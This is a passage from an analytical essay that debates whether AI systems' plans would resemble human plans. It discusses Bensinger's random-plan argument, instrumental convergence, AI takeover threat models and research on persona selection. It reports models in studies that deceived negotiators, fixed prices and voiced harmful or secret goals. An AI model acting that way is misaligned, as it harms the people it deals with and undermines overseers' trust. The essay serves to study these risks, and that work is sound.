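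Bensinger partly concedes this in a footnote. The fourth premise compares machine learning with two extremes, a random draw and a civilization of people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann. He writes in the footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation of machine learning systems. He uses them to make the point that these systems lack the psychological traits all people share and won't stay weak forever. The random draw is therefore an illustration, and the argument depends mainly on networks lacking those shared traits.

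### What the restatement changes

Kokotajlo's rewording of the argument rests entirely on neural networks lacking what biology and culture contribute to human plans. He expects the networks' distribution of plans to differ from the human one much more than any two people's distributions differ from each other. He concludes that this difference is a reason to expect disaster, because of instrumental convergence.

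This version no longer involves drawing from all the plans that could be written down. One participant suspected that critics had misread "randomly" as meaning without any preference for simplicity, although Bensinger had given shorter plans more weight. Kokotajlo's wording avoids this confusion because it leaves the machine's prior unspecified. It also fits another commenter's reading, that Bensinger meant random from a human point of view, from which other people's plans naturally don't look random.

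The reworded argument still relies on instrumental convergence, and more heavily than the original did. In the original, a known prior and a requirement of success together determine what share of the plans is lethal, even if nobody can calculate it. The restated premises establish only that the machine's distribution is unusual. To conclude that disaster would follow, one must also assume that dangerous plans are so common among successful ones that sampling from almost any prior except the human one would produce them.

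The comparison with "any two humans" is also less demanding than it sounds, because two people can differ greatly. A monk and an arms dealer given the same sum of money would rarely make the same plan for it. Kokotajlo acknowledged that many would say some people's goals are fundamentally opposed to others'. The claim about networks could be true by this standard without showing much about whether their plans are worse than the worst human ones.

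He also suggested that the AI systems now being built will be more alien than literal aliens. A commenter who agreed imagined people bringing alien children to Earth and raising them in an orphanage on television, video games and the internet. These aliens would have human culture without human biology, and the commenter still expected them to be more like people than language models are. An opponent expected "mostly earthlings in alien bodies" if the aliens had brains of similar size and a roughly parallel evolution, but refused to rank them against language models, saying the answer would depend on too many details. Much of the disagreement concerns the relative importance of biology and culture, which the experiments on human planning also leave open.

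### The older argument from evolution

The idea that people are alike and other minds need not be goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he argued from genetics that every person must have the same basic mental machinery. A complex biological trait needs many genes that work together. If six genes are all necessary and each occurs independently in a tenth of the population, only one individual in a million has all six:

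0.1^6 = 0.000001

Natural selection can hardly favor a gene that is useful only alongside other rare genes. The genes for a complex trait must instead spread one after another, each becoming nearly universal before the next, which depends on it, can become common. By the time a trait is complex, everyone has it, apart from sex differences and cases where a mutation has broken it. Yudkowsky applied this argument to emotions and planning, and concluded that people must be "very nearly clones".

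Yudkowsky (2006) gave an earlier, shorter version of the argument and credited the rule to evolutionary psychologists. In *On Universality and Uniqueness*, two of them, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, address the difficulty that every individual has a unique combination of genes, which seems to rule out a universal human nature. They believe evolutionary biology can reconcile the two, because evolution produces both the shared design and the variation around it.

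Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay thought he had overstated the rule. A gene that depends on another can spread even if only 20% of the population has the other one, as long as it does no harm in individuals who lack the other. Selection for it is then five times weaker, but that may still be enough. Some genes are also advantageous only while they are rare, so evolution can preserve several types of individual indefinitely. One commenter suspected that human personalities include such types.

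A reply in the same discussion accepts that the rule does not hold for ideas or for things people make, a more important limit for the debate about plans. People can change many parts of an idea at once, so ideas needn't spread piece by piece as genes do. The genetic argument therefore supports a shared ability to feel fear or think ahead, but it gives no reason to expect people to share the plans, recipes and careers they copy from one another.

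The next day, in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky contrasted the similarity among humans with the variety of possible minds. On his map of possible minds, all of humanity is a tiny dot. He wrote that any two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia, since people and petunias at least share some ancient molecular machinery. Phil Goetz, a commenter, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected the comparison, because sharing parts doesn't make two things alike. The philosopher Aaron Sloman had already written about the structure of this space in 1984, as Yampolskiy (2014) notes in *The Universe of Minds*.

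The size of the space doesn't establish where machine learning will end up in it. Most possible settings of a language model's weights would produce gibberish, yet training reliably finds settings that produce grammatical English. Yudkowsky's own main lesson was to avoid generalizing over all possible minds. If a mind can be specified in a trillion bits or less, there are about 2^(one trillion) candidates, and any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. He recommended asking what a particular mind would do given how it is built, which for neural networks means studying what training does to them.

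Bensinger nevertheless uses the 2008 essay in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), which he wrote after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a version with explicit premises. He cites it to support the premise that AI systems won't share human values if nobody tries to align them, since possible minds can have an enormous variety of goals. Here he discusses goals as well as plans, and is more exact about instrumental convergence. For his conclusion to follow, it must be strong enough that a wide variety of goals favor killing everyone whenever there is a way to do so that is sufficiently reliable and takes few enough resources.

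### Modelling people without resembling them

Bensinger argues that learning from human text need not give language models human ways of planning, because a system can model people without resembling them, just as a program can model clouds without being a cloud. He thinks most ways of imitating people successfully would involve a complex and alien process. He doubts that systems like GPT can become capable enough to invent brain emulation, but expects the problem to arise if they do.

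Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make the same distinction in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She has to know how each of them behaves, which is different from learning to play one typical drunk, and she can do it sober. Similarly, a language model learns to predict an enormous number of writers, and the machinery it uses may differ from that of any one writer.

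These comparisons support the claim that neural networks work differently from people, but a different process can still produce human plans. A program that predicts plans also produces them, whereas a program that forecasts rain doesn't produce rain. The actress could predict exactly what each drunk would order next. Her sobriety would matter only if she had to predict a drunk unlike any she had studied, or if she stopped predicting and ordered for herself.

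The book is mostly about what an AI would do for itself. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that it uses an analogy with human evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet they came to want many other things, and some use contraception. Training likewise selects an AI for its behavior without settling what the AI will want. If it doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, he said, people tend to die as a side effect. On this account, a machine's plans could differ from human ones even if it understood people perfectly, because it would use that understanding for other ends. The supplement adds that developers no longer train language models on prediction alone, but also reward correct answers to math problems and responses that another AI model rates highly.

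A commenter under Bensinger's post argued that networks and brains must learn similar models because they learn from similar data with similar objectives. Another replied that this description also fits *Solomonoff induction*, which would represent the world in a completely different way from a person. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction for a computer with unlimited power, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. The first commenter answered that this ideal predictor would in effect simulate whole worlds with people in them, so the text it produced would be text that people had written. The second objected that having people somewhere inside a model doesn't mean they choose its plans.

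Both commenters had a point. If the ideal predictor only continues human text, simulated people write the plans, but if someone attaches a reward and has it choose actions, the plans serve the reward. The first commenter agreed that two such agents could have identical models of the world and still make different plans, or even kill each other.

### Asking what a person would do

Another commenter proposed using a predictor without having it plan for itself. The user asks it to predict how a human would do a task, rather than telling it to do the task, and then follows the answer. The plans people would use are very different from the full set of plans that work, so Bensinger would have to show that the human plans are dangerous too.

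This is a good answer for tasks that people have often done. The training text contains many human attempts at planning a dinner, a visa application or a small business, and a good predictor can reproduce the common ones. But Bensinger's argument concerns tasks that nobody has managed. If asked how a person would achieve fast brain emulation this year, an accurate predictor should describe a plan that fails, because a person would produce a plan that fails.

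The user could ask for a successful plan instead, but then it might no longer be a human one. Suppose the predictor has to continue a document that contains a working plan for brain emulation. It considers two possible authors, a human with a prior probability of 99.9% and an advanced AI with 0.1%. Say that a human would write a working plan once in a million attempts, and the AI once in two. The weights are then

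human: 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000001

AI: 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

With these invented numbers, the probability that the AI is the author is about 99.8%. Success is such strong evidence against a human author that the system would mostly predict what an AI would write. The user could insist that the author is human, but would then get either a plan that fails or one of the rare flukes that succeed. The training text contains hardly any such flukes, so nobody could check whether the prediction was accurate.

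Many tasks lie between these extremes. In 1961 nobody had landed on the moon, but people worked out how within a decade, by steps that engineers could understand. A predictor could perhaps imitate such a project by predicting what a team would do next, adding the result to the record, and repeating this thousands of times. If it stayed accurate throughout, it would resemble Bensinger's civilization of von Neumanns more than his random draw. But small errors could accumulate, and the further the imagined project went beyond the training text, the less human evidence there would be to correct them.

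The predictor might also be accurate because it works out what a person wants and then plans towards that goal itself. This works well as long as its plans match the person's. On an unfamiliar task, it could predict a plan that the person would not make, and its user might have no way to tell.

Even a faithful imitation of a person would have that person's faults. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post about building AI this way, one commenter shared the worry that people, and therefore imitations of people, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. A project to emulate brains at superhuman speed would be both extreme and unusual. The proposal is therefore the best answer to Bensinger for goals people have plenty of experience with, and a weaker one the closer a goal is to the kind he had in mind.

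### Whether "different" is enough

Pope thought Bensinger had to describe the machine's prior and show how it differs from what human learning produces. The commenter dxu asked why it wasn't enough that the two differ, since an arbitrary bias unlike the human one would be unlikely to produce the same kinds of plans. Pope replied that people's inductive biases also differ, yet people are not all irreconcilably opposed. He said that surgically separating a patient's brain hemispheres significantly changes the brain's architecture, but such patients don't all acquire alien values. He added that training on human data passes some human biases on to the machine.

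The disagreement becomes clearer with a measure called *total variation distance*, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two planners give to any set of plans. Let D be the set of dangerous plans and δ the distance between a human and a machine planner. Then

P_human(D) - δ ≤ P_machine(D) ≤ P_human(D) + δ

If 1% of human plans for some task are dangerous and the distance δ is 0.05, at most 6% of the machine's plans are dangerous. If δ is 0.9, the share could be anything from zero to 91%. A small distance therefore guarantees that the machine is nearly as safe as people at that task, while a large one leaves open whether it is safer or more dangerous.

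dxu is right that a difference between the two distributions is enough to remove a reason for confidence. The fact that human plans have mostly turned out tolerably is a reason to trust an AI's plans only if the distributions are close, so a critic only has to show that they aren't. But Bensinger and Kokotajlo draw a stronger conclusion, that disaster is likely, so they must show that the machine's distribution leans towards D. Pope is right that this requires some description of the distribution. A partial one would be enough if it established that dangerous plans make up nearly all the successful ones under every prior that training could plausibly produce. Their argument for this is instrumental convergence, but that argument also depends on the prior, given the question about the length of takeover plans.

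Kokotajlo put the burden of proof on those who say that things will probably be fine. This is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to build something that might kill everyone, since the builders impose the risk on other people. But it doesn't make disaster probable, and an unknown prior doesn't support a high estimate of the danger any more than a low one. Pope saw evidence on both sides about whether brains and networks converge on similar inductive biases. He thought the evidence favored convergence by a small or moderate margin, and he called the implications for alignment murky.

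Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, of the AI company Mechanize, make a related complaint about the 2025 book in their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. In the annotated copy in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, they say that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to, although the book comes closest. The charge of unfalsifiability fits the claims about plans for superhuman goals, because nobody can yet collect a sample of those plans. It fits Kokotajlo's comparison less well, because researchers can give the same ordinary problem to many people and to a network, and measure whether the network's plans differ from people's plans more than people's plans differ from one another.

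## The case that training on human text passes the distribution on

Pope told dxu that networks trained on human data pick up some human inductive biases. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a reason for hope, but considered it wishful thinking until somebody argued for it more carefully. Such an argument can start from what pretraining rewards.

### Why prediction copies frequencies

Pretraining penalizes a language model by -log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty, called the loss, is zero if that probability was 1 and very large if it was close to 0.

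Suppose that in stories about a car that won't start, 70% of drivers call a garage and 30% call a friend. A model that gives the garage 99% and the friend 1% does well on most stories but loses 6.6 bits whenever a driver calls a friend, so its average loss is about 2.0 bits. A model that gives each option 50% loses 1 bit. A model that gives them 70% and 30% loses 0.88 bits on average, and no other pair of numbers does better. In general,

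average loss = H(P_text) + KL(P_text ‖ P_model)

H(P_text) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. No model can reduce it, so pretraining can lower the loss only by reducing the other term, the KL divergence from section 1. This pushes a model towards the frequencies of written human plans, which are close to the quantity that Kokotajlo expected to differ.

The formula does not favor good plans. If one driver in twenty tries to tow the car with a washing line, the best prediction gives that plan a probability of 5%. Few drivers in the stories steal the next car in the street, although that would get them to work, so a good predictor gives theft a low probability. A model can therefore pick up people's unstated norms, their mistakes and their tendency to overlook options.

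People also plan differently, so a model predicts text better if it picks up clues about whose plan it is reading. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe giving the start of a story to a version of Anthropic's model Claude that had only been pretrained. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference, which is a recognizably human and slightly dishonest plan.

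### What text leaves out

The model learns the frequencies in the text, which are not the frequencies in life. A plan gets into the text only if somebody writes it down:

P_text(plan) ∝ P_human(plan) × P(somebody writes it down | plan)

Suppose 95% of stranded drivers phone for help and 5% repair the engine with a pair of tights, and the second group is ten times as likely to write about what happened. Tights then appear in 0.5 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 34%, of the written accounts. A model that predicted this text perfectly would overestimate how often stranded drivers use tights by a factor of nearly seven.

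Writers also skip steps that every reader can fill in. A recipe doesn't mention standing up or opening the cupboard. Successful fraudsters rarely publish their methods, so accounts of fraud mostly describe people who got caught. Tiredness, pain and fear affect which plans people are willing to carry out, but a written plan often contains only the result, such as a decision to take the lift. A model can learn that people with heavy bags avoid stairs, but stairs don't tire or hurt it, so it lacks that reason to avoid them in situations the text doesn't cover.

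Like any count of finished plans, text also leaves out most of the options that people considered and rejected. These gaps distort the human distribution, but the distribution in the text is still related to it, because people thought of nearly all the plans in the text.

### Language models as distilled minds

Jacob Cannell, a commenter on Bensinger's post, argued that text passes on ways of thinking as well as plans. In machine learning, *distillation* means training one network to reproduce the output of another, which gives the first much of what the second learned. Cannell regards text as the output of human brains, so in his view a language model is a distillation of the language areas of a great many brains and acquires human biases and limitations along with human abilities. He concluded that alien thoughts were never going to be a problem.

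His view depends on a theory of the brain that he set out in 2015. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views of the brain. In one, which is popular in evolutionary psychology, the brain is a collection of specialized modules that evolved for particular purposes. In the other, it is mainly a general learning system. The difference matters for Yudkowsky's genetic argument that all people share complex mental machinery. If genes mostly supply a way of learning, a machine without those genes could still learn much of what people learn, given similar experience. But if the brain relies mostly on specialized modules, text contains only the effects of those modules.

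Cannell also thought that brains and networks would converge even without human text, because physics allows only a narrow range of efficient solutions. Pope went further and doubted that any general intelligence could work on principles fundamentally different from the brain's. He cited singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks. He took it to imply that a network's inductive biases depend heavily on its data, not only on its design or training method.

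Training on human text is only loosely comparable to distillation. In distillation, an engineer can show the student all the probabilities that the teacher gives for an input, whereas a written sentence shows only what one writer chose on one occasion. Distillation also trains the student to match the teacher's output, so the student can have a very different design. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that models produce plans like those of humans than to the claim that they think like humans.

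### The ideal predictor

dxu raised the previous section's objection from Solomonoff induction in reply to Cannell. dxu argued that Cannell's argument would prove too much, because it would imply that AIXI, an imaginary agent that uses Solomonoff induction to pursue a reward, thinks like a person. dxu wanted researchers to look inside networks and check whether their concepts have counterparts in human thought.

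Cannell answered that researchers had done this for more than a decade, and mentioned sparse coding, a theory in which the brain's first visual area represents each image with only a few active cells. dxu replied that two systems can use the same encoding scheme and still learn different concepts. After skimming the papers Cannell had cited, dxu thought that most of them either made no claim strong enough to support Cannell's conclusion or made one without justifying it.

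AIXI is a better objection to the claim about thinking than to the claim about plans, because even a very strange predictor can reproduce how often different plans appear in writing. But dxu wanted to know what plans such a system would produce when someone used it as a planner, and whether they would be unusually dangerous compared with human ones.

Cannell had already granted that agents with the same model of the world can want different things. But a language model learns from records of human thinking, which contain plans and value judgments as well as facts, so he expected it to take on human values to some degree. He found this hopeful because developers can choose what a model learns from.

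If a language model learned only facts from text, we would have no more reason to expect it to plan like a person than to expect AIXI to. The case for inheritance therefore depends on Cannell's claim that the model acquires goals along with the facts. This is plausible while the model continues human text, but later training for reward can change which plans it produces.

### Where the two sides part

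Cannell's opponent argued that every similarity Cannell had listed between language models and people, such as their learning methods and cognitive biases, should hold even more strongly for hypothetical alien children raised in an orphanage on Earth. If those children would still be stranger than people, the opponent reasoned, language models must be even stranger.

Cannell thinks of minds as software that culture writes, and he compares human software running on graphics chips, on alien brains and on the ape brains that people have. He points out that children from uncontacted tribes have grown up in distant civilizations and become much like everyone around them. Their example shows how much culture can change people with the same biology, but because those children had human brains, it doesn't show what culture would do to a different kind of brain.

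Research on human planning partly supports each side. Rats look ahead without human culture, so at least that ability is older than human culture. Children copy useless steps that chimpanzees leave out, so people seem unusually disposed to learn from culture. Alien children without this disposition might watch the same television and learn different habits. A language model gets something like this disposition from its training objective, because it predicts badly if it leaves out a useless step that writers usually include.

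### Comparing networks with brains and with each other

Some researchers have compared language models with brains directly. In a typical study, a scanner records people's brain activity as they read or listen to sentences. The researchers run the same sentences through a language model and use its internal activations to predict the recordings, usually by fitting a regression on some sentences and testing it on others. Cannell relied on such research when he said that language models learn the same representations as the brain's language areas.

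Researchers disagree about how much such results show. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence among models, and even between models and the human brain, as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) cite two criticisms of the brain studies. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) warned that regressions with very many inputs can inflate the scores and may fail to identify models that resemble the brain. Soni and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of measure can change which models appear most brain-like.

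Even an undisputed match would be little evidence about plans, because the people in these studies are understanding sentences, and someone can understand a story about a burglary without being likely to plan one.

A larger body of work compares networks with one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks learn from different kinds of data. One test compares how a vision network represents pictures with how a language model represents their captions. If the vision network represents photographs of a tram and a bus similarly, the language model should represent their captions similarly too.

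Gröger and colleagues found that the usual similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks use more numbers to represent each item, which increases the similarity that some measures find by chance. Deeper networks also score higher because researchers commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for two 24-layer networks is the best of 576 comparisons.

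To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures and recalculated the whole score, including the search for the best layers. They repeated this many times and took as their threshold a value that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. If the real score s is above the threshold τ, and 1 is a perfect match, the corrected score is

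(s - τ) / (1 - τ)

Otherwise it is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

They applied this correction to 1,024 pictures with captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbors that are the same in both networks. Chance alone would give about 1% (10 in 1,023), whatever the networks' width. This measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart the items are.

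Others dispute how to read this. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over all layers can remove the trend, so they consider convergence of the whole pattern an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations, and argues that researchers need to study how a system uses its representations in a task.

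These results give some support to Cannell's idea that networks converge because they learn from the same world, but they are weaker evidence that networks become specifically human. Some of the vision models learned from pictures without captions, so their agreement with language models may come more from the things in the pictures than from the people who wrote about them. If so, aliens that saw the same things might also form similar representations of them.

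The results also concern only representations. Two planners can both represent "call a garage" as more similar to "call a friend" than to "walk home" and still choose among the three at very different rates. The closest extension to planning would compare models that predict the results of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes that area as largely unexplored.

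### Which human data passes on human biases

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to Pope's claim in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. They began by drawing samples from a human prior. Each participant saw a grid of 16 red or white tiles, with one covered, and guessed the covered tile's color, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the grid. The next participant received the completed grid with a different tile covered. After many steps, grids that people find natural came up often.

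For comparison, Kumar and colleagues trained a small neural network to fill in covered tiles as people had. It was right more than 99% of the time. They then started from random grids and had the network fill in one tile at a time. The resulting grids had about as many red tiles as the human ones, but also reflected the network's own biases.

The difference showed up in a game in which a player uncovers tiles to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human grids than on the network's. Kumar and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train artificial agents to play. These agents did better on the network's grids, even though they had trained only on the human ones.

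Both results count against a simple version of the inheritance argument. A network can predict human choices almost perfectly on familiar material and still produce a different distribution when it works from its own output. This network was tiny and started from random grids unlike the ones it had learned from, so a large language model may do much better. The agents learned only from grids that people produced, yet they didn't acquire the human bias.

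Kumar and colleagues then collected 9 to 12 written descriptions of each of 500 human grids. While learning the game, new agents also had to predict a numerical summary of a description of the hidden grid. These agents did better than the original ones on human grids and worse on the network's grids, so their pattern of success resembled people's. Agents trained with descriptions that only listed the row and column of every red tile still did better on the network's grids.

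People had written about lines, shapes and letters, and Kumar and colleagues think the agents acquired the bias from these abstract concepts. Short computer programs that drew the grids gave a similar result, provided the programs could reuse shared parts. So the agents could acquire the bias without human language, but raw human data was not enough.

This is the most direct support here for Pope's claim, and it concerns behavior. But it doesn't compare plans, because Kumar and colleagues measured how many white tiles players uncovered, not the order in which they chose them. The agents were also small networks that received descriptions of the grids they were searching. A language model, by contrast, has to extract concepts from text about everything and apply them to situations nobody has described to it.

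*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) suggests that a language model might supply human concepts without the right frequencies. It calls natural language a vast reservoir of human concepts, but it did not find an unmodified language model effective at inferring general rules from examples. To obtain a human-like prior, the researchers added a small network to a pretrained model and fitted it to people's judgments. Language models were much weaker then, so the result is stronger evidence that a model can have the concepts without the right frequencies than that today's models do.

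### Assistants as characters

People mostly use language models as assistants, which developers train further after pretraining. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, which they call the persona selection model, an assistant's plans are the plans that such a character would make.

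Some of their evidence comes from training models on narrow tasks. Models trained to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for have expressed a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples explicitly requested insecure code. The code was the same, but the request changed what it implied about the person writing it. Another group found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled such behavior, and the same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

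In another example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper could do this, but the model has no body. Training on human text had apparently given the model a human plan that did not account for the model's own limits.

Human text also includes fictional machines as characters. When Anthropic's researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example from stories about AI takeover. A model can therefore learn plans that people imagine for machines but would not make for themselves. The plans people do make can also be bad. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

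Assistants also make mistakes that few people would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or contradicting themselves about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues think that in these cases the model is portraying a human-like character badly. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any odd behavior could be explained as a bad portrayal. It also doesn't matter whether an unusual plan comes from an alien goal or a failed imitation if we only want to know how often a machine produces each plan.

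Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and only plays the character. At the other, the model works like a simulator, and only the characters have goals. One of their experiments counts against the view that a trained assistant is still purely a predictor of text. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message instead of answering it, it gave the harmless result a probability of 88% and the harmful one 1%. Before its later training, the same model typically gave each result about 50% across many versions of the test.

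Anthropic's shorter statement, the *persona selection model*, goes further and describes human-like behavior as a default that developers wouldn't know how to avoid. Neither text compares how often assistants and people make particular plans. Even if the theory is right, an assistant has the habits of one selected character, and that character's plans could vary much less than those of the population whose writing it came from.

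Marks and colleagues did not think the theory became worse at predicting behavior during 2025, although developers greatly expanded later training that year. But they think it could become less useful if that training grows further, or if AI systems work in settings with no human precedent. One of their examples is a system that directly operates the machinery in hundreds of factories in different places. No person has done that job, so the training text contains no such person's plans for the system to copy.

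## The objection that danger depends on how a system chooses among plans

When a system has no human plan to copy, its behavior depends partly on how it chooses among the plans it can produce. Some participants in the debate think how it chooses was always the main question. In their view, nobody can predict anything from the make-up of the set of possible plans without knowing how a system chooses from it.

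### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from, made the fullest case for this objection in a January 2026 essay. He was responding to Zack M. Davis, who had called instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology". Turner traces Davis's idea to Bensinger's random-plan argument, according to which the danger comes from the task itself.

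Davis's view has some appeal. The reference entry *instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Anyone who found it could infer that aliens with advanced technology had built it, without knowing its purpose, because many different goals would lead them to build something like it. This inference assumes that the aliens choose what serves their goals, which is already a claim about how they select plans, even though it seems to require no knowledge of their minds.

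Turner uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how a system computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. One reader worried that "psychology" suggests a human-like mind but agreed with the point. The reader added that nobody fears a rock will seize power, because a rock has no purposes that power would serve.

Turner thinks Davis and Bensinger conflated two claims. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give a system a reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power. The other claim, which Turner calls *success-conditioned convergence*, is that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behavior. Bensinger's random draw is an argument for the claim about plans, although he called it instrumental convergence.

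Turner accepts that the world limits what any planner can do. He imagines having a few minutes in a hallway with a one-way door to bananas at one end and a one-way door to apples at the other. Nobody there can eat both, however they think, but the layout doesn't determine which door they take. Turner says the same of dangerous and safe plans. The world determines how much less likely a system is to succeed if it restricts itself to safe plans, a loss he calls the *alignment tax*, but whether a system accepts that loss depends on the system.

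At one extreme, a task may have no safe solution. Turner's example is torturing everyone forever, where the danger lies in the task itself. At the other extreme, safe plans are easy to find, and any danger comes from how the system chooses among plans. He thinks the tasks people disagree about fall between these extremes.

The two plans from section 1 show how much the method of choosing matters. Plan A is 10 bits long and works one time in ten, while plan B is 12 bits long and works nine times in ten. Suppose B is dangerous and A is harmless. The table gives the probability that a system ends up with B, first with B at 12 bits and then at 14.

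| How the system chooses | B at 12 bits | B at 14 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Draws plans by length and keeps one that would work | 69% | 36% |
| Takes the plan most likely to work | 100% | 100% |
| Draws plans by length and takes the first with at least a 5% chance of working | 20% | 6% |
| Rejects dangerous plans | 0% | 0% |

The alignment tax is the same for every system in the table. The most reliable plan works 90% of the time and the most reliable safe plan works 10% of the time, so requiring a safe plan lowers the highest possible success rate by 80 percentage points.

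Turner argues that both kinds of convergence need an assumption about how a system chooses plans. The claim that most successful plans are dangerous requires a distribution over successful plans, and weighting them by length is one assumption about how a system comes up with plans. An AI that is averse to lying will settle on a different plan from one that hates people. The claim that most goals lead to power-seeking depends on how a system turns a goal into a plan. Turner has proved theorems of this kind, but they apply only to systems that meet certain conditions. Systems that always choose the best policy can meet them, and so can some that settle for a good enough result.

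He does not conclude that advanced AI will be safe. He leaves open a weaker conjecture, that training a system hard for success will by default make it select dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so common. Evidence about what training produces could count for or against this conjecture.

### Longer plans and shortcuts

The 14-bit column illustrates the earlier objection, from a reader of Bensinger's post, that takeover plans may take longer to describe. Two extra bits divide B's prior weight by four, so A now has about 64% of the total among plans that succeed. B's greater reliability offsets 3.2 bits of extra length, so B loses its lead once it is more than 3.2 bits longer than A.

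The same reader suspected that Bensinger was tacitly assuming an AI that maximizes its chance of success. If an AI instead searches until it finds a plan that seems good enough, the reader argued, the danger depends on the AI's biases, which only evidence can reveal. In the table, lengthening B doesn't affect the choice of a system that takes the plan most likely to work, but a system that stops at the first plan that seems good enough chooses B much less often.

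The dangerous plan can also be the shorter one, because a harmful shortcut may save work. A plan to test a drug is shorter if it leaves out asking the patients for consent. Under a simplicity prior, a plan that is 20 bits shorter because of a harmful shortcut is about a million times as probable as the harmless version.

A system could still avoid the shortcut if training had made it averse to harm, but the aversion would have to be strong. If it makes the harmful plan a thousand times less likely, that plan is still about a thousand times more likely than the harmless one. If it makes the plan a billion times less likely, the odds reverse. If the aversion makes a plan ten times less likely for each harmful step, a takeover with nine such steps becomes a billion times less likely, while a shortcut with one becomes only ten times less likely. In this invented model, a short, slightly harmful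 plan is therefore harder to prevent than an elaborate takeover. The model assumes that the system recognizes each harmful step and that its aversion doesn't weaken on unfamiliar tasks, which critics of current training doubt.

### When most plans are dangerous

The best reply to Turner in his comments uses an analogy from physics. Two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door. The commenter asks why a person who closes the door will not trap more than 55% of the particles on the left. A good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the gas are so uneven. This explains why an ordinary person will fail, even though a device could in principle succeed by tracking the particles and moving the door extremely fast to let them through in only one direction.

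The explanation improves with the number of particles. With 100 particles, the chance of finding more than 55 on the left is about 14%. With 10,000, the chance of finding more than 5,500 on the left is less than one in 10^22. The commenter thought something similar might hold for plans. If nearly every program that leads to a working brain emulation also kills everyone, this might explain most of the danger, even though a system could in principle choose one of the exceptions. To refute this explanation, a critic would need to show more than that such a choice is possible.

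Turner answered that it would still be wrong to say the problem lies in the space of programs rather than in how people generate a distribution over them. The commenter partly agreed, but thought it might be fine to blame the space if a uniform or length-weighted prior is implied. They left open whether AI is really like the gas.

The analogy works for gas because an ordinary person closes the door without regard to where the particles are. But developers choose the training text and rewards partly to influence which plans come out. The result depends on how large that influence is compared with the imbalance it has to overcome. Turner is right that a count of plans can't settle this alone, but if the imbalance is large enough, many ways of choosing will give the same bad result.

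Another commenter pointed out that what Turner calls psychology is a prior over policies, since it includes rules such as "never take an unsafe action", which give some policies a probability of zero. Training supplies that prior for a neural network.

### Whether training samples networks at random

In the discussion of Bensinger's post, Pope rejected the idea that training resembles drawing at random from all the networks with a low loss. He cited a 2021 theoretical paper as evidence that training favors solutions that lie close together in large clusters in the space of possible weight settings. A commenter replied that even if the paper was right, training would still pick at random, but more often from broad regions than narrow ones. Someone else noted that the paper's results came from a toy model with unusual networks.

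Pope thought this reply conceded his point, since any training method is random sampling under some bias. He asked why plan length in existing formal languages should describe what training does, and why it should describe training better than it describes human learning.

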